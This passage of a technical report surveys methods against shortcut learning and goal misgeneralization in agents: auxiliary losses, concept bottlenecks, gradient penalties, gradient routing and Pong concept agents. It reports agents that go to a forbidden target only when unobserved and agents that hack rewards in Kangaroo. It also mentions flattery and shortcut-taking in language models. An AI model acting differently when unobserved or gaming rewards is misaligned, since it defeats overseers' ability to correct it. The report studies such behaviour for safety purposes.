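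Garcin and colleagues then added auxiliary losses. Training the actor to predict how the game would change raised scores for the two algorithms that train on large batches, but not for the third. A loss that arranged the features by differences in value generally lowered scores. They suspect that the choice of target matters less than whether the actor learns something that holds across levels. If so, the coin's position relative to the player is probably a better target than its coordinates in the level, because those coordinates partly identify the level.

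Losses on the critic also changed the actor's features, even though the two networks shared no layers. The critic's estimates steer the policy's updates, and the agent began to visit frames that contained more of the information relevant to the critic's loss. In the algorithm where this could be tested, the actor did not extract a larger fraction of the available information. The side effect on the actor generally lowered scores.

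A coin loss should therefore be applied to the actor's encoder or, in agents like Langosco and colleagues', to the shared encoder. A trial should also record which frames each group of agents sees, since the loss might change behaviour by changing the training data. Garcin and colleagues measured scores and information, but not which of two goals an agent pursued. Their generalization theorem covers only new levels drawn from the training distribution, where the coin would still be at the end.

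### A test with colour, shape and texture

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment that comes closest to answering the question directly. An agent in a small room with four objects chooses one by walking onto it. In training, one object differs from the other three in colour, shape and texture, and choosing it earns a reward of 1. The agent can therefore earn full reward by looking for the odd colour, the odd shape or the odd texture. In the test, one object has the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, while the fourth is not odd in any way.

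Some agents had an extra head that learned to produce sentences. The target sentence described an object when the agent stood next to it, and explained why the agent's choice was right or wrong after it chose. One group of agents learned without sentences. Three other groups learned with sentences that mentioned only one property, which was colour for one group, shape for another and texture for the third. All four groups had the same rewards and the same kind of training levels, and the agents needed no sentences in the test.

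| Property | Agents that chose by it without sentences | Agents that chose by it after sentences about it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The figures are shares of test choices, averaged over three training runs per group. Agents trained without sentences chose an object that was odd in some way 95% of the time, so they were competent, but they favoured colour. If the designer had wanted agents to choose by shape, adding the sentences would have raised their success from 24% to 88%. Three runs are few, but the standard deviation between runs was at most 7.6 percentage points, and the increases for shape and texture were over 60 points.

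The three supervised groups went for different objects, even though they had the same kind of head and the same kind of sentences. The results therefore can't be explained by an extra head making training more stable or forcing the network to encode more. Every agent also had to reconstruct the image it saw, which gave even the unsupervised group a reason to encode shape and texture, but that group still preferred colour. Adding a loss that singled out a property removed that preference.

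Lampinen and colleagues ran further controls on other versions of the puzzle, in which only one property was odd or the correct property changed between episodes. In these versions, the agent did not benefit from receiving the sentences as input or from randomly chosen sentences. In the basic puzzle, predicting the sentences raised the agent's success rate from 61.9% to 91.3% in the two-dimensional room and from 29.5% to 92.7% in a three-dimensional one. These results measure the agent's competence, so only the confounded test is evidence about its goals.

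The odd colour and the odd shape were confounded in training because they always belonged to the same object. But colours and shapes recombined between episodes, so a triangle might be red in one and green in the next. Lampinen and colleagues note in a footnote that this lets a network separate the properties. It can't predict the word "triangle" from colour alone. Coin labels on ordinary CoinRun levels don't help a network separate the coin from the wall, so the result is better evidence for labelling frames in which the coin and the wall vary independently than for labelling the ordinary levels.

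Some of the sentences also came close to stating the designer's goal. After a correct choice, the target had a form like "Correct because it is uniquely" followed by the property. A coin coordinate is more like a description of a feature, and the confounded test can't show whether descriptions alone would have been enough, because it always used both kinds of sentence.

This experiment directly tests the last of the three links from representation to behaviour, since the agents' choices followed the labelled property when the other properties favoured a different choice. The confounded test included no probe or causal intervention, so the first two links are inferred. The sentence head and the policy head both read the output of the agent's memory, so the sentence head's loss shaped the same vector the agent used to compute its actions, which may have helped.

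### Targets with the same information in different forms

The form of the labels may also affect generalization. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained agents to uncover patterns on 4 × 4 boards. The agent turns over one tile at a time, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each white tile. It practises on many boards so that it can work out a new one quickly, which is called meta-learning.

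People created the boards through a chain of guesses. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the result with a different tile covered. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict covered tiles on these boards with over 99% accuracy, then used it to generate new boards in the same way. The machine boards had similar statistics but lacked some of the regularities that people like. People did better on the human boards, but an agent trained only on human boards did better on the machine boards.

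Kumar and colleagues then trained the agent's encoder to predict a vector that represented the whole hidden board, and varied where the vector came from. Some vectors came from DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs for drawing each board. One version of DreamCoder could build a library of reusable subroutines.

| Prediction target | Boards on which the agent did better |
|---|---|
| None | Machine |
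| People's descriptions | Human |
| Template sentences listing every red tile | Machine |
| Programs with a library | Human |
| Programs without a library | Human, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.11) |
| The board itself | No clear difference (p = 0.25) |

Predicting people's descriptions made the agent play better on human boards and worse on machine boards than the agent with no prediction target. Predicting programs with a library had the same two effects. Predicting template sentences, the board itself, or vectors from a generic network trained to fill in covered tiles improved play on both kinds of board. The vector result rules out the idea that any network's features would have made the agent more human-like.

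The template sentences specify each board completely, so people's descriptions can't have contained more information about where the red tiles were. The descriptions organised that information differently, with phrases such as "U shape", and DreamCoder's library contained a subroutine for the same shape. Comparisons between prediction targets are more trustworthy than comparisons with the agent that had no target, because Kumar and colleagues tuned that agent's settings separately and gave it a batch size of 16 instead of 256.

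Every agent in this experiment has the same goal of finding red tiles, so there is no confound for the labels to break. The experiment concerns which regularities an agent learns to exploit in pursuing that goal. It is relevant to the coin problem because the form of the labels changed how well the agents played on machine boards, which they never saw in training. Labels on the training levels alone can therefore affect behaviour elsewhere. The experiment doesn't address whether they can also reverse a preference between two goals.

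### Speed prediction in driving agents

In behaviour cloning, an agent learns to copy a demonstrator's recorded actions and receives no reward. A shortcut here is anything in the recordings that predicts the demonstrator's next action without being the reason for it. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes one such shortcut, the inertia problem. The paper's network drives a simulated car using a camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command. In the recordings, a car that has stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later. The network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. The share of episodes that failed because of inertia rose as the network was trained on more hours of the same kind of recorded driving.

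Codevilla and colleagues added a head that predicts the car's speed from the image features. They reasoned that the encoder would have to detect free road, bends and traffic lights, and that the network would rely less on the speed it receives as input. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached their destination in time and without a collision.

| Traffic | Training conditions, without the head | Training conditions, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
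|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The head helped in all six cases, but some gains are more convincing than others. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times, its success rate in dense traffic varied by up to 38 percentage points, so a gain of 11 points there could easily be luck. On empty roads it varied by only 4 points, so the rise from 66% to 90% is much less likely to be luck.

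It's less clear that the head worked by fixing the inertia problem. This comparison measures successful trips, not stalled cars, and Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars stall after they added the head. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) later proposed a causal method to fix inertia instead of speed prediction, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still lists inertia among the problems of drivers trained by imitation.

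Speed is also an odd label to choose for changing the network's goal, because the shortcut is to rely on speed. Predicting it doesn't break the correlation, since the recordings are unchanged and a stopped car still usually stays stopped. A head that makes speed easy to read from the image could have given the network a second way to take the same shortcut. The success rates suggest that the useful features mattered more. The recordings weren't fully confounded, though, because some frames show the car setting off, from which the network could learn what a green light means.

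### Losses that match human gaze

Where a demonstrator looks is a better clue to the reason for an action than the car's speed. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games and trained agents to copy their play. In a confounded version of each game, the image also showed the player's previous action. Players often repeat an action, so an agent can copy the action shown instead of learning the game.

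Their loss averages the size of the last convolutional layer's activations at each place in the image and penalises differences between the result and a map of the player's gaze. An older method, GRIL, uses a separate head to predict gaze coordinates. The table shows averages over the games, with eight training runs for each game and method. Its last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the average drop when the indicator appears.

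| Method | Gain over plain cloning, ordinary games | Gain over plain cloning, with the indicator | Score lost to the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | – | – | 30% |
| Separate gaze head (GRIL) | 5.2% | 12.8% | 25% |
| Activations matched to gaze (GABRIL) | 13.0% | 27.1% | 22% |

Both gaze losses made the agents somewhat less dependent on the indicator, but much of the gain was a general improvement in play. Matching the activations worked better than the separate head, perhaps because a separate head has its own weights and can predict the gaze position from features that the policy ignores. GABRIL's loss acts on how active the policy's own features are at each place, and it also reduces activity where people don't look.

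Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is robust to the confounder if people's gaze doesn't depend on the confounder and the whole representation can be reconstructed from the gaze map. The second condition means that the representation, like the single number in the linear example, can't hold any information beyond what is in the gaze map. They acknowledge that a useful agent needs more information than that, so the proof doesn't cover the agents they trained.

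Gaze broke the confound in these games because the indicator appeared in its own part of the screen and players had no reason to look at it. In CoinRun, a player who looks at the coin is also looking almost directly at the end wall, so a gaze map from ordinary levels would barely separate the two.

Researchers have since applied the idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains such a model with the loss

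action loss + λ D(G‖S),

where G is the share of human gaze on each patch of the image and S is the share of the model's attention. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ.

In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of loss on 18 tasks with real robots, such as placing a cup on a plate, with 100 attempts per task and method. The loss raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%. In half the attempts, they moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. Success rose from 40.3% to 50.3% in these changed scenes and from 55.8% to 66.8% in familiar ones. In relative terms, success was 28% lower in changed scenes than in familiar ones without the gaze loss and 25% lower with it, so the loss mostly improved competence in general.

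The benefit depended on the weight of the auxiliary loss, λ, and on its targets. On six of the tasks, the robots succeeded 59.5% of the time without the loss and 73.5% with λ = 0.001. The gain disappeared with λ = 0.01 (58.0%), and success fell to 38.0% with λ = 10. Wrong targets also reduced success, to 49.5% when the target spread attention evenly over the image and 55.5% when it pointed to the centre. Gaze positions estimated by software gave 67.2%, more than half the benefit of real gaze.

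Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results from the same type of loss in *Gaze Prompts*. The loss raised average success across six two-handed tasks from 26.3% to 33.3%, but success fell from 42% to 20% at folding a towel and from 16% to 8% at clearing a table. With 50 attempts per task, the drop in table clearing could be chance, but the drop in towel folding is less likely to be. Zhou and colleagues kept the value of λ from the earlier method. A different value might have worked better, given how sensitive Pani and colleagues' robots were to λ.

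Zhou and colleagues' own method draws a crosshair on the camera image where a person would look. An eye tracker supplies the position during training, and a small network predicts it afterwards. Average success rose to 56.0%. When they removed the crosshair from a trained robot that stacked bowls, its success fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% that the auxiliary loss had achieved. Much of the advantage therefore came from showing the policy where a person would look as it chose each action. The sentences that Lampinen and colleagues supplied as input did not help, but the crosshair marks a place the robot should act on and remains available after training.

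Both robot studies test whether supervising a model's attention improves its actions, which partly addresses the first two links. Neither set up two goals that fit the demonstrations equally well, so they don't show which goal the robot would pursue if the two conflicted.

### The coin experiment that is still missing

No one seems to have directly tested an auxiliary coin loss by training a CoinRun agent to predict the coin's position and then moving the coin. An arXiv search found no such study, and none of the CoinRun and maze studies in the earlier sections includes this test or an equivalent one for the cheese.

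Lampinen and colleagues' design would transfer well. The previous section proposed comparing agents with true and shuffled coin labels on the same unrewarded frames. A third group could instead predict the wall's position on those frames. If the agents with true coin labels went for the coin and the third group ran past it, the coin labels would be the only plausible explanation. A fourth group, with coin labels only on ordinary frames, would show whether labels can help when they don't break the confound.

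The coin is likely to be a harder case than shape. Lampinen and colleagues' agents chose by shape 24% of the time even without sentences, so they already used it somewhat, whereas the CoinRun agent's late features seem to lack the coin. An agent also has to get colour from the image, but it can run right with hardly any help from its encoder. The experiment should therefore try several values of λ and choose among them by reward on ordinary levels and by how well a probe finds the coin on separate frames. Lampinen and colleagues set theirs so that the sentence loss and the main losses were about equal early in training.

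## Restricting which features the decision can use

An auxiliary loss can make the coin easy to find in an agent's representation, but the part of the network that chooses actions may not use that information. A stronger option is to control which features the decision can depend on. Designers can make every decision pass through chosen concepts, penalise the network for reacting to a known decoy, remove a labelled shortcut from the representation, or confine what the network learns from certain episodes to a part they can switch off. These methods also influence which features the network learns, whereas retraining the last layer, which helped with the waterbirds, only reweights features it already has.

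### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck splits a network in two. One part, g, predicts a set of concepts from the input x. The other part, f, computes the decision from those predictions alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such networks to recognise 200 species of birds in photographs through 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their joint version minimises

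error on the species + λ × error on the concepts.

This has the same form as an auxiliary loss, but here f has no other input, so it has to use the concepts. A sequential version trains g on the concepts first and then trains f on g's predictions. An independent version trains f on the true concept labels and gives it g's predictions only at test time.

Koh and colleagues tested whether bottlenecks prevent shortcuts by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, such as a forest path. In the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species.

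| Model | Error, original photographs | Error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Auxiliary concept loss, no bottleneck | 16.2% | Not reported |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks made far fewer errors than the standard network when the backgrounds changed, although they still misclassified almost half the birds. They did worse than the standard network on the original photographs, so a general gain in accuracy can't explain the difference. Koh and colleagues attribute it to concepts that species share. Many species have black wings, for example, and each appears in a different kind of place in training, so no single background is associated with black wings.

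The background still predicted every concept label, because all images of a species had the same labels and the same kind of place. A network could have memorised which concepts go with each of the 200 places, but recognising a black wing is probably easier. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) warns that these shared labels introduce artifacts. For example, an image of a black-winged species has the label for black wings even when the wings are hidden, so the network has to infer the colour from something else.

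The table is missing the most important number here, which would show how much the bottleneck adds to the effect of the concept labels. The network with only an auxiliary loss also had those labels.

In CoinRun, the coin appears in only one context, so a bottleneck, like an auxiliary loss, needs labelled frames in which the coin and the wall are independent. In the earlier toy model, an auxiliary loss on such frames raised a faint coin signal to only 20% of the action's weight, because the wall stayed in the representation. But if the coin is the only concept in the bottleneck, its share is 100%.

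However, an agent given only the coin's position can't dodge enemies. The designer has to include every feature the agent needs for the task and leave out those it would need to pursue the proxy goal. Koh and colleagues also caution against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Leakage

A concept unit can carry more information than its label. Suppose a unit should output the coin's direction c, which is +1 for right and −1 for left, but instead outputs c + 0.1w, where w is the wall's direction, coded the same way. Its four possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign always matches the coin's direction, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But a policy network can also recover the wall's direction, since the wall is on the right exactly when the output is 1.1 or −0.9.

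This is called leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model gets better at predicting that a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its concept "young". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, so a defence against shortcuts can fail because the model learns a different one.

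Leakage is most likely when the concepts are not enough for the task. If a CoinRun bottleneck leaves out the enemies, training on the reward will make the encoder put information about enemies into the coin unit. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes adding unlabeled units to the bottleneck as a remedy. That may be fine for accuracy, but it is a bad idea for controlling goals, because the extra units can encode information about the wall. Connections that bypass the bottleneck have the same problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls them a direct route for task-relevant information.

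One way to measure leakage is to compare a model with the best predictor that uses the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 87%, the extra 7 percentage points must come from something else. Finding no excess is less informative, because a model that predicts its concepts badly could leak information and still score below 80%.

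*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. It shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. This makes the concepts meaningless, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance (10% with ten classes). The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. An older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer could read the class from continuous concept values.

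Rounding the concepts reduces leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses "hard" bottlenecks, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept. In the coin example, rounding the output to +1 or −1 removes all information about the wall. Binary concepts can still leak, because a network can encode other information in a concept's wrong answers.

Another defence is to keep the main loss from changing the concepts. In an agent, this means training the encoder on concept labels, freezing it, and then using the reward to train only the policy. Koh and colleagues' results show why this may matter. Their networks used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a model trained jointly on both losses,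 with a weight of only 0.01 on the concept loss, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. Its final layers had learned to rely on something other than what the labels described. Researchers could easily run the same causal intervention on an agent with a bottleneck.

### Penalising reliance on a decoy

When the designer knows what the network should ignore, a penalty can discourage it from using that part of the input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's predictions. For one image, their loss is

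error on the label + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂L/∂x_d)²,

where x_d is pixel d, L is the sum of the log probabilities of all classes, and A_d is 1 for pixels that the designer marks as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. They also add a standard penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues first tested the method on tiny images in two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone therefore gave perfect accuracy, as in confounded training. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but switched to the other rule when the researchers penalised gradients at the corners. The switch required marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

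Ross and colleagues judged which rule a network had learned by where its gradients were largest, but the penalty itself changes those gradients. Their next experiment is a better test because it measures behaviour. They added a grey square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit y. The square's shade was 255 − 25y in training, so it identified the digit, but was random in the test. A network trained without the penalty got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Penalizing gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

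This is strong evidence that a penalty can change which of two features a network relies on, even when both predict every training label. The penalty doesn't require images in which the square and the digit disagree, because it uses the square's location. In CoinRun, a designer could likewise mark the end wall's pixels in ordinary levels. But unlike the squares, the wall also shows where the player can move.

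The weight λ is hard to choose when validation images contain the same decoy, because a network that uses the decoy may then score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the label error are similar in size. A pixel with a small gradient can also still matter, because when a network is very confident, small changes to the pixel may have no effect even though a large one would.

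Later results were less encouraging. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained 30 networks per condition on small sets of simple drawings and found that the gradient penalty rarely did better than training on labels alone. In one case, they trained networks to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones, then tested whether the networks could tell plain triangles from circles. With 100 training images, accuracy on this test was 62.3% with labels alone and 60.6% with the gradient penalty. With 1,000 images, it was 84.6% and 82.2%, respectively.

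They suggest that the gradients of the two losses may pull the weights in opposite directions, and that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach the right one. Their method instead alternates between training the network on the labels and training an added layer to make the features of the whole image resemble those of the important region alone. It reached 81.3% with 100 images and 91.6% with 1,000.

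The two sets of results are compatible. Ross and colleagues' networks had one obvious decoy, and once they stopped using it, the digit was easy to learn. Tao and Shokri's networks had to find a subtle feature from few examples, and forbidding one wrong cue still left many others. The coin is probably more like Tao and Shokri's subtle feature, since it covers only a few pixels.

### Making the representation independent of the shortcut

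A gradient penalty uses marks that show where the decoy is. A different method is needed when the labels only identify which shortcut is present, such as a water background. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) penalise the network if its representation differs between images with and without the shortcut. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same.

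The penalty alone would do harm. If waterbirds usually appear on water, even a representation of nothing but the bird differs between the two backgrounds, so the penalty would suppress useful information. Makar and colleagues therefore weight each image by

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v),

where y is the kind of bird and v is the background. Suppose both kinds of bird and both backgrounds are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 90% of images. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. The rare combination counts nine times as much per image, and in the weighted data the bird and the background are independent.

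Makar and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that if the penalty's distance is at most τ, changing the correlation raises the average loss less than 2τ above its value on uncorrelated data. They tested the method on images of birds and on chest X-rays. In the X-ray experiment, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They left out most women without pneumonia, so that sex predicted the diagnosis 90% of the time in training. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

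| Method | Same correlation in the test | No correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

These are averages over five runs. Adding the penalty to the weights helped when the correlation disappeared and cost almost nothing when it didn't.

The method assumes overlap, which means that every combination of label and shortcut occurs in training. In fully confounded training, P(y, v) is zero for some combinations, so the weights are undefined. For an agent, unrewarded frames could supply the missing combinations. In the earlier linear example, the representation was z = ac + bw, where c is the direction of the coin and w is the direction of the wall. On frames where the two directions are independent, z takes the values ±a + b when the wall is on the right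 and ±a − b when it is on the left. These two sets of values match only if b = 0. Reward on the ordinary levels then makes a > 0, and the agent follows the coin.

This would need labels for the wall but not for the coin. It would also remove the wall from the representation, whereas an auxiliary coin loss can leave it there. But the agent could then no longer use information about the wall for any other purpose, which could make it clumsier.

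### Proxies that need no features

Removing the wall may not be enough, because a constant in the action head can also favour running right, as in the previous section's toy model. A constant doesn't pass through any concept, has no input gradient and is independent of every label, so none of the methods above would remove it.

A bottleneck at least lets the designer make the coin outweigh the constant. In that toy model, the coin's influence relative to the constant grew with the square of the coin signal's strength, which the designer can set. If the coin unit outputs 3 for right and −3 for left, the coin has nine times the constant's influence, and the agent turns back for a coin on its left. The designer could also delete the constant, although a deeper policy network could produce one in other ways.

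### Gradient routing

A different approach lets the network learn the unwanted behaviour but confines it to one part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients during training by a mask that depends on the data. Where the mask is 1, the network learns from an example normally. Where it is 0, the activations still contribute to the output, but the example doesn't change the weights that produced them. The designer can therefore choose which part of the network learns from which data, and later switch a part off.

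Their reinforcement learning experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with two randomly placed squares, Diamond and Ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The designer wants the agent to go to Diamond. But each square is under oversight only with probability p, and without oversight the training process has no information about which square the agent has reached. The agent can see whether a square is under oversight.

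The policy network had two expert subnetworks, one for Diamond and one for Ghost, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached Diamond under oversight, Cloud and colleagues used the episode to train only the Diamond expert, and they trained the gate to select it. They did the same with the Ghost expert when the agent reached Ghost under oversight. Episodes without oversight trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers used only the Diamond expert.

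They compared this with two alternatives. "Naive" training gave −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any square otherwise. Those agents learned to avoid Ghost under oversight and to go to a nearby Ghost without it. Agents trained with data filtering, which used only episodes with oversight, failed to learn even with long training. The Diamond expert did fairly well with 1% oversight, and with 5% it matched what the alternatives achieved with six times as much. Much of the alternatives' improvement at high oversight came from the test grids having more squares under oversight.

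In this report's terms, the naive agents were reward hacking, since reaching a nearby Ghost when there was no oversight earned more reward than reaching a distant Diamond. That makes the result more impressive. An auxiliary loss has to counteract a reward that favours the proxy, but here the reward could strengthen the proxy in a part of the network that the designers then switched off.

Unlabelled trips to Ghost don't also train the Diamond expert, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to "absorption". Once the labelled episodes have made one expert good at reaching Ghost, that expert also produces most of the agent's behaviour on unlabelled trips, so the rest of the network has little to learn from them. They saw something similar in a language model with 303 million parameters. When they routed what it learned from the word "California" to a single activation, related words such as "Oregon"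 and "Sacramento" also became associated with that activation.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the gridworld is simple and that the method is sensitive to its settings. The agent must also keep behaving coherently after losing part of its network. CoinRun poses a further obstacle because no episode on an ordinary level can be assigned to just one goal. Routing would need some levels where the coin and the end are apart, and it would have to work better than simply rewarding the agent on those levels.

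### The enemy paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an enemy paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) on Pong and eight other games. A SCoBot receives a list of objects with properties such as position. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree that a person can read.

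The tree for Pong unexpectedly showed that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the enemy follow the ball, and the correlation between their vertical positions was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the enemy's position may have been a more reliable signal.

To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on images then did about as badly as random agents. A random agent scores −20.7 in the normal game, where losing every point gives −21. The researchers then trained SCoBots without the enemy in their list of objects.

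| Agent | Score in normal Pong | With the enemy invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot with the enemy | 17.2 | About the level of random play |
| SCoBot without the enemy | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The scores are averages over three training runs. Removing the enemy concept did not reduce performance in the normal game, and it required no new levels or changes to the reward. The researchers also removed other concepts, such as colours, so the scores don't isolate the effect of removing the enemy concept. But only that removal can explain why the agent stopped depending on the enemy.

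This is the clearest case in which restricting an agent's features corrected a proxy. It worked because the agent could still use the ball's position, which was enough to play well. The test with the invisible enemy was easy for the corrected agent because it never receives the enemy's position, so both versions of the game are identical to it. The result guarantees that the agent no longer uses this proxy, but it may still rely on others. Delfosse and colleagues took the concepts directly from the game's memory, so they in effect edited the agent's input. If the agent had needed to learn the concepts from images, information about the enemy's position could have leaked into the other concepts.

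Removing concepts did not solve every problem. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents hacked the reward by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for progress towards the baby.

### Changed games and hidden correlations

Pong was not an isolated case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created HackAtari, a collection of over 200 variations of 33 Atari games. Most variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, in Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a road, one variation stops the cars.

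About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played both the original and a variation. Their scores improved on 13 of the games. Deep agents usually got worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

Agents that received objects instead of images were insensitive to changes in colour, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores sharply. SCoBots did best, with losses under 30% on 9 of the 15 games. A list of objects removes shortcuts that depend on colours or backgrounds, but it keeps every correlation between the objects.

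Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and have learned the wrong policies. This is well supported for Pong, where the decision tree revealed the shortcut. For many other games, the only evidence is a lower score, which could also mean that the agent doesn't know what to do in a situation it has never seen. For example, a chicken that stands still in front of parked cars may have lost the ability to play well without pursuing any proxy goal.

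An agent misled by correlations between objects might do better with a model of what causes what. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) proposes COMET, a tool that tries to recover a game's rules. It finds the memory cells that determine each object's position, then searches for simple equations that predict how those cells change.

In Pong, COMET found the ball's speed, but it also based its rule for the enemy's movement on the ball's vertical speed, because the two almost always match. The true rule, that the enemy moves down when the ball is below it, is more complicated, and the search favours simple equations. Although COMET is meant to separate causes from correlations, it relied on the same correlation as the agents. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the enemy's rule changes, or asking a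 language model which rule makes sense. They did not train agents on the extracted models, so whether a causal model would change an agent's goal is still untested.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

Most of these methods require the designer to know the shortcut. Makar and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because what a model should ignore depends on the problem. Recent work often makes the same assumption. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite texts so that the shortcut, such as the gender in a biography, has a different value. It assumes that the shortcut and its possible values are known.

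A bottleneck doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, even though the designer lists what the agent may use instead of what it must ignore. In Pong, that list included the enemy paddle, which looked like a sensible thing for a player to watch.

Designers can also look for the shortcut after training. Makar and colleagues suggest using maps that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. In Pong, such maps were misleading because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the deep agents appear to be playing for the right reasons. The decision tree was more useful because it showed how the agent used each object, although someone still had to read it and notice the problem.

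Ross and colleagues propose an automatic search for alternative networks. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network with a penalty for relying on them, and repeats. An expert then picks the network that seems to work for the best reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although nobody had marked the squares. In CoinRun the search could fail at the start, because a network that always runs right has no large gradients to mark.

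*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) relies on shortcuts being simple. It puts a small network, called a lens, in front of the classifier and trains it to make the classifier fail by changing the image slightly. Since the lens is small, it can remove only simple features, and the classifier has to learn from what remains. The method works without shortcut labels, provided the intended feature is more complex than the shortcut. A coin is a small, bright object in one place, so a lens might well remove it.

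## Supervising activations in language-model agents

Designers could correct the Pong agent by deleting the enemy paddle from a list of objects. A language model works from text and has no such list, but its activations often contain directions that correspond to abstract properties, such as flattering the user or taking a shortcut. Researchers have begun to use these directions in training. Some add a loss on the activations or shift the activations while the model learns. Others read the activations with a probe and make the result part of the reward.

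### Breaking a tie or opposing the reward

In CoinRun, the intended goal and the proxy earn the same reward during training, so supervision only has to make the agent favor the intended goal. When a flawed reward is higher for the proxy, supervision also has to counteract the incentive to pursue it.

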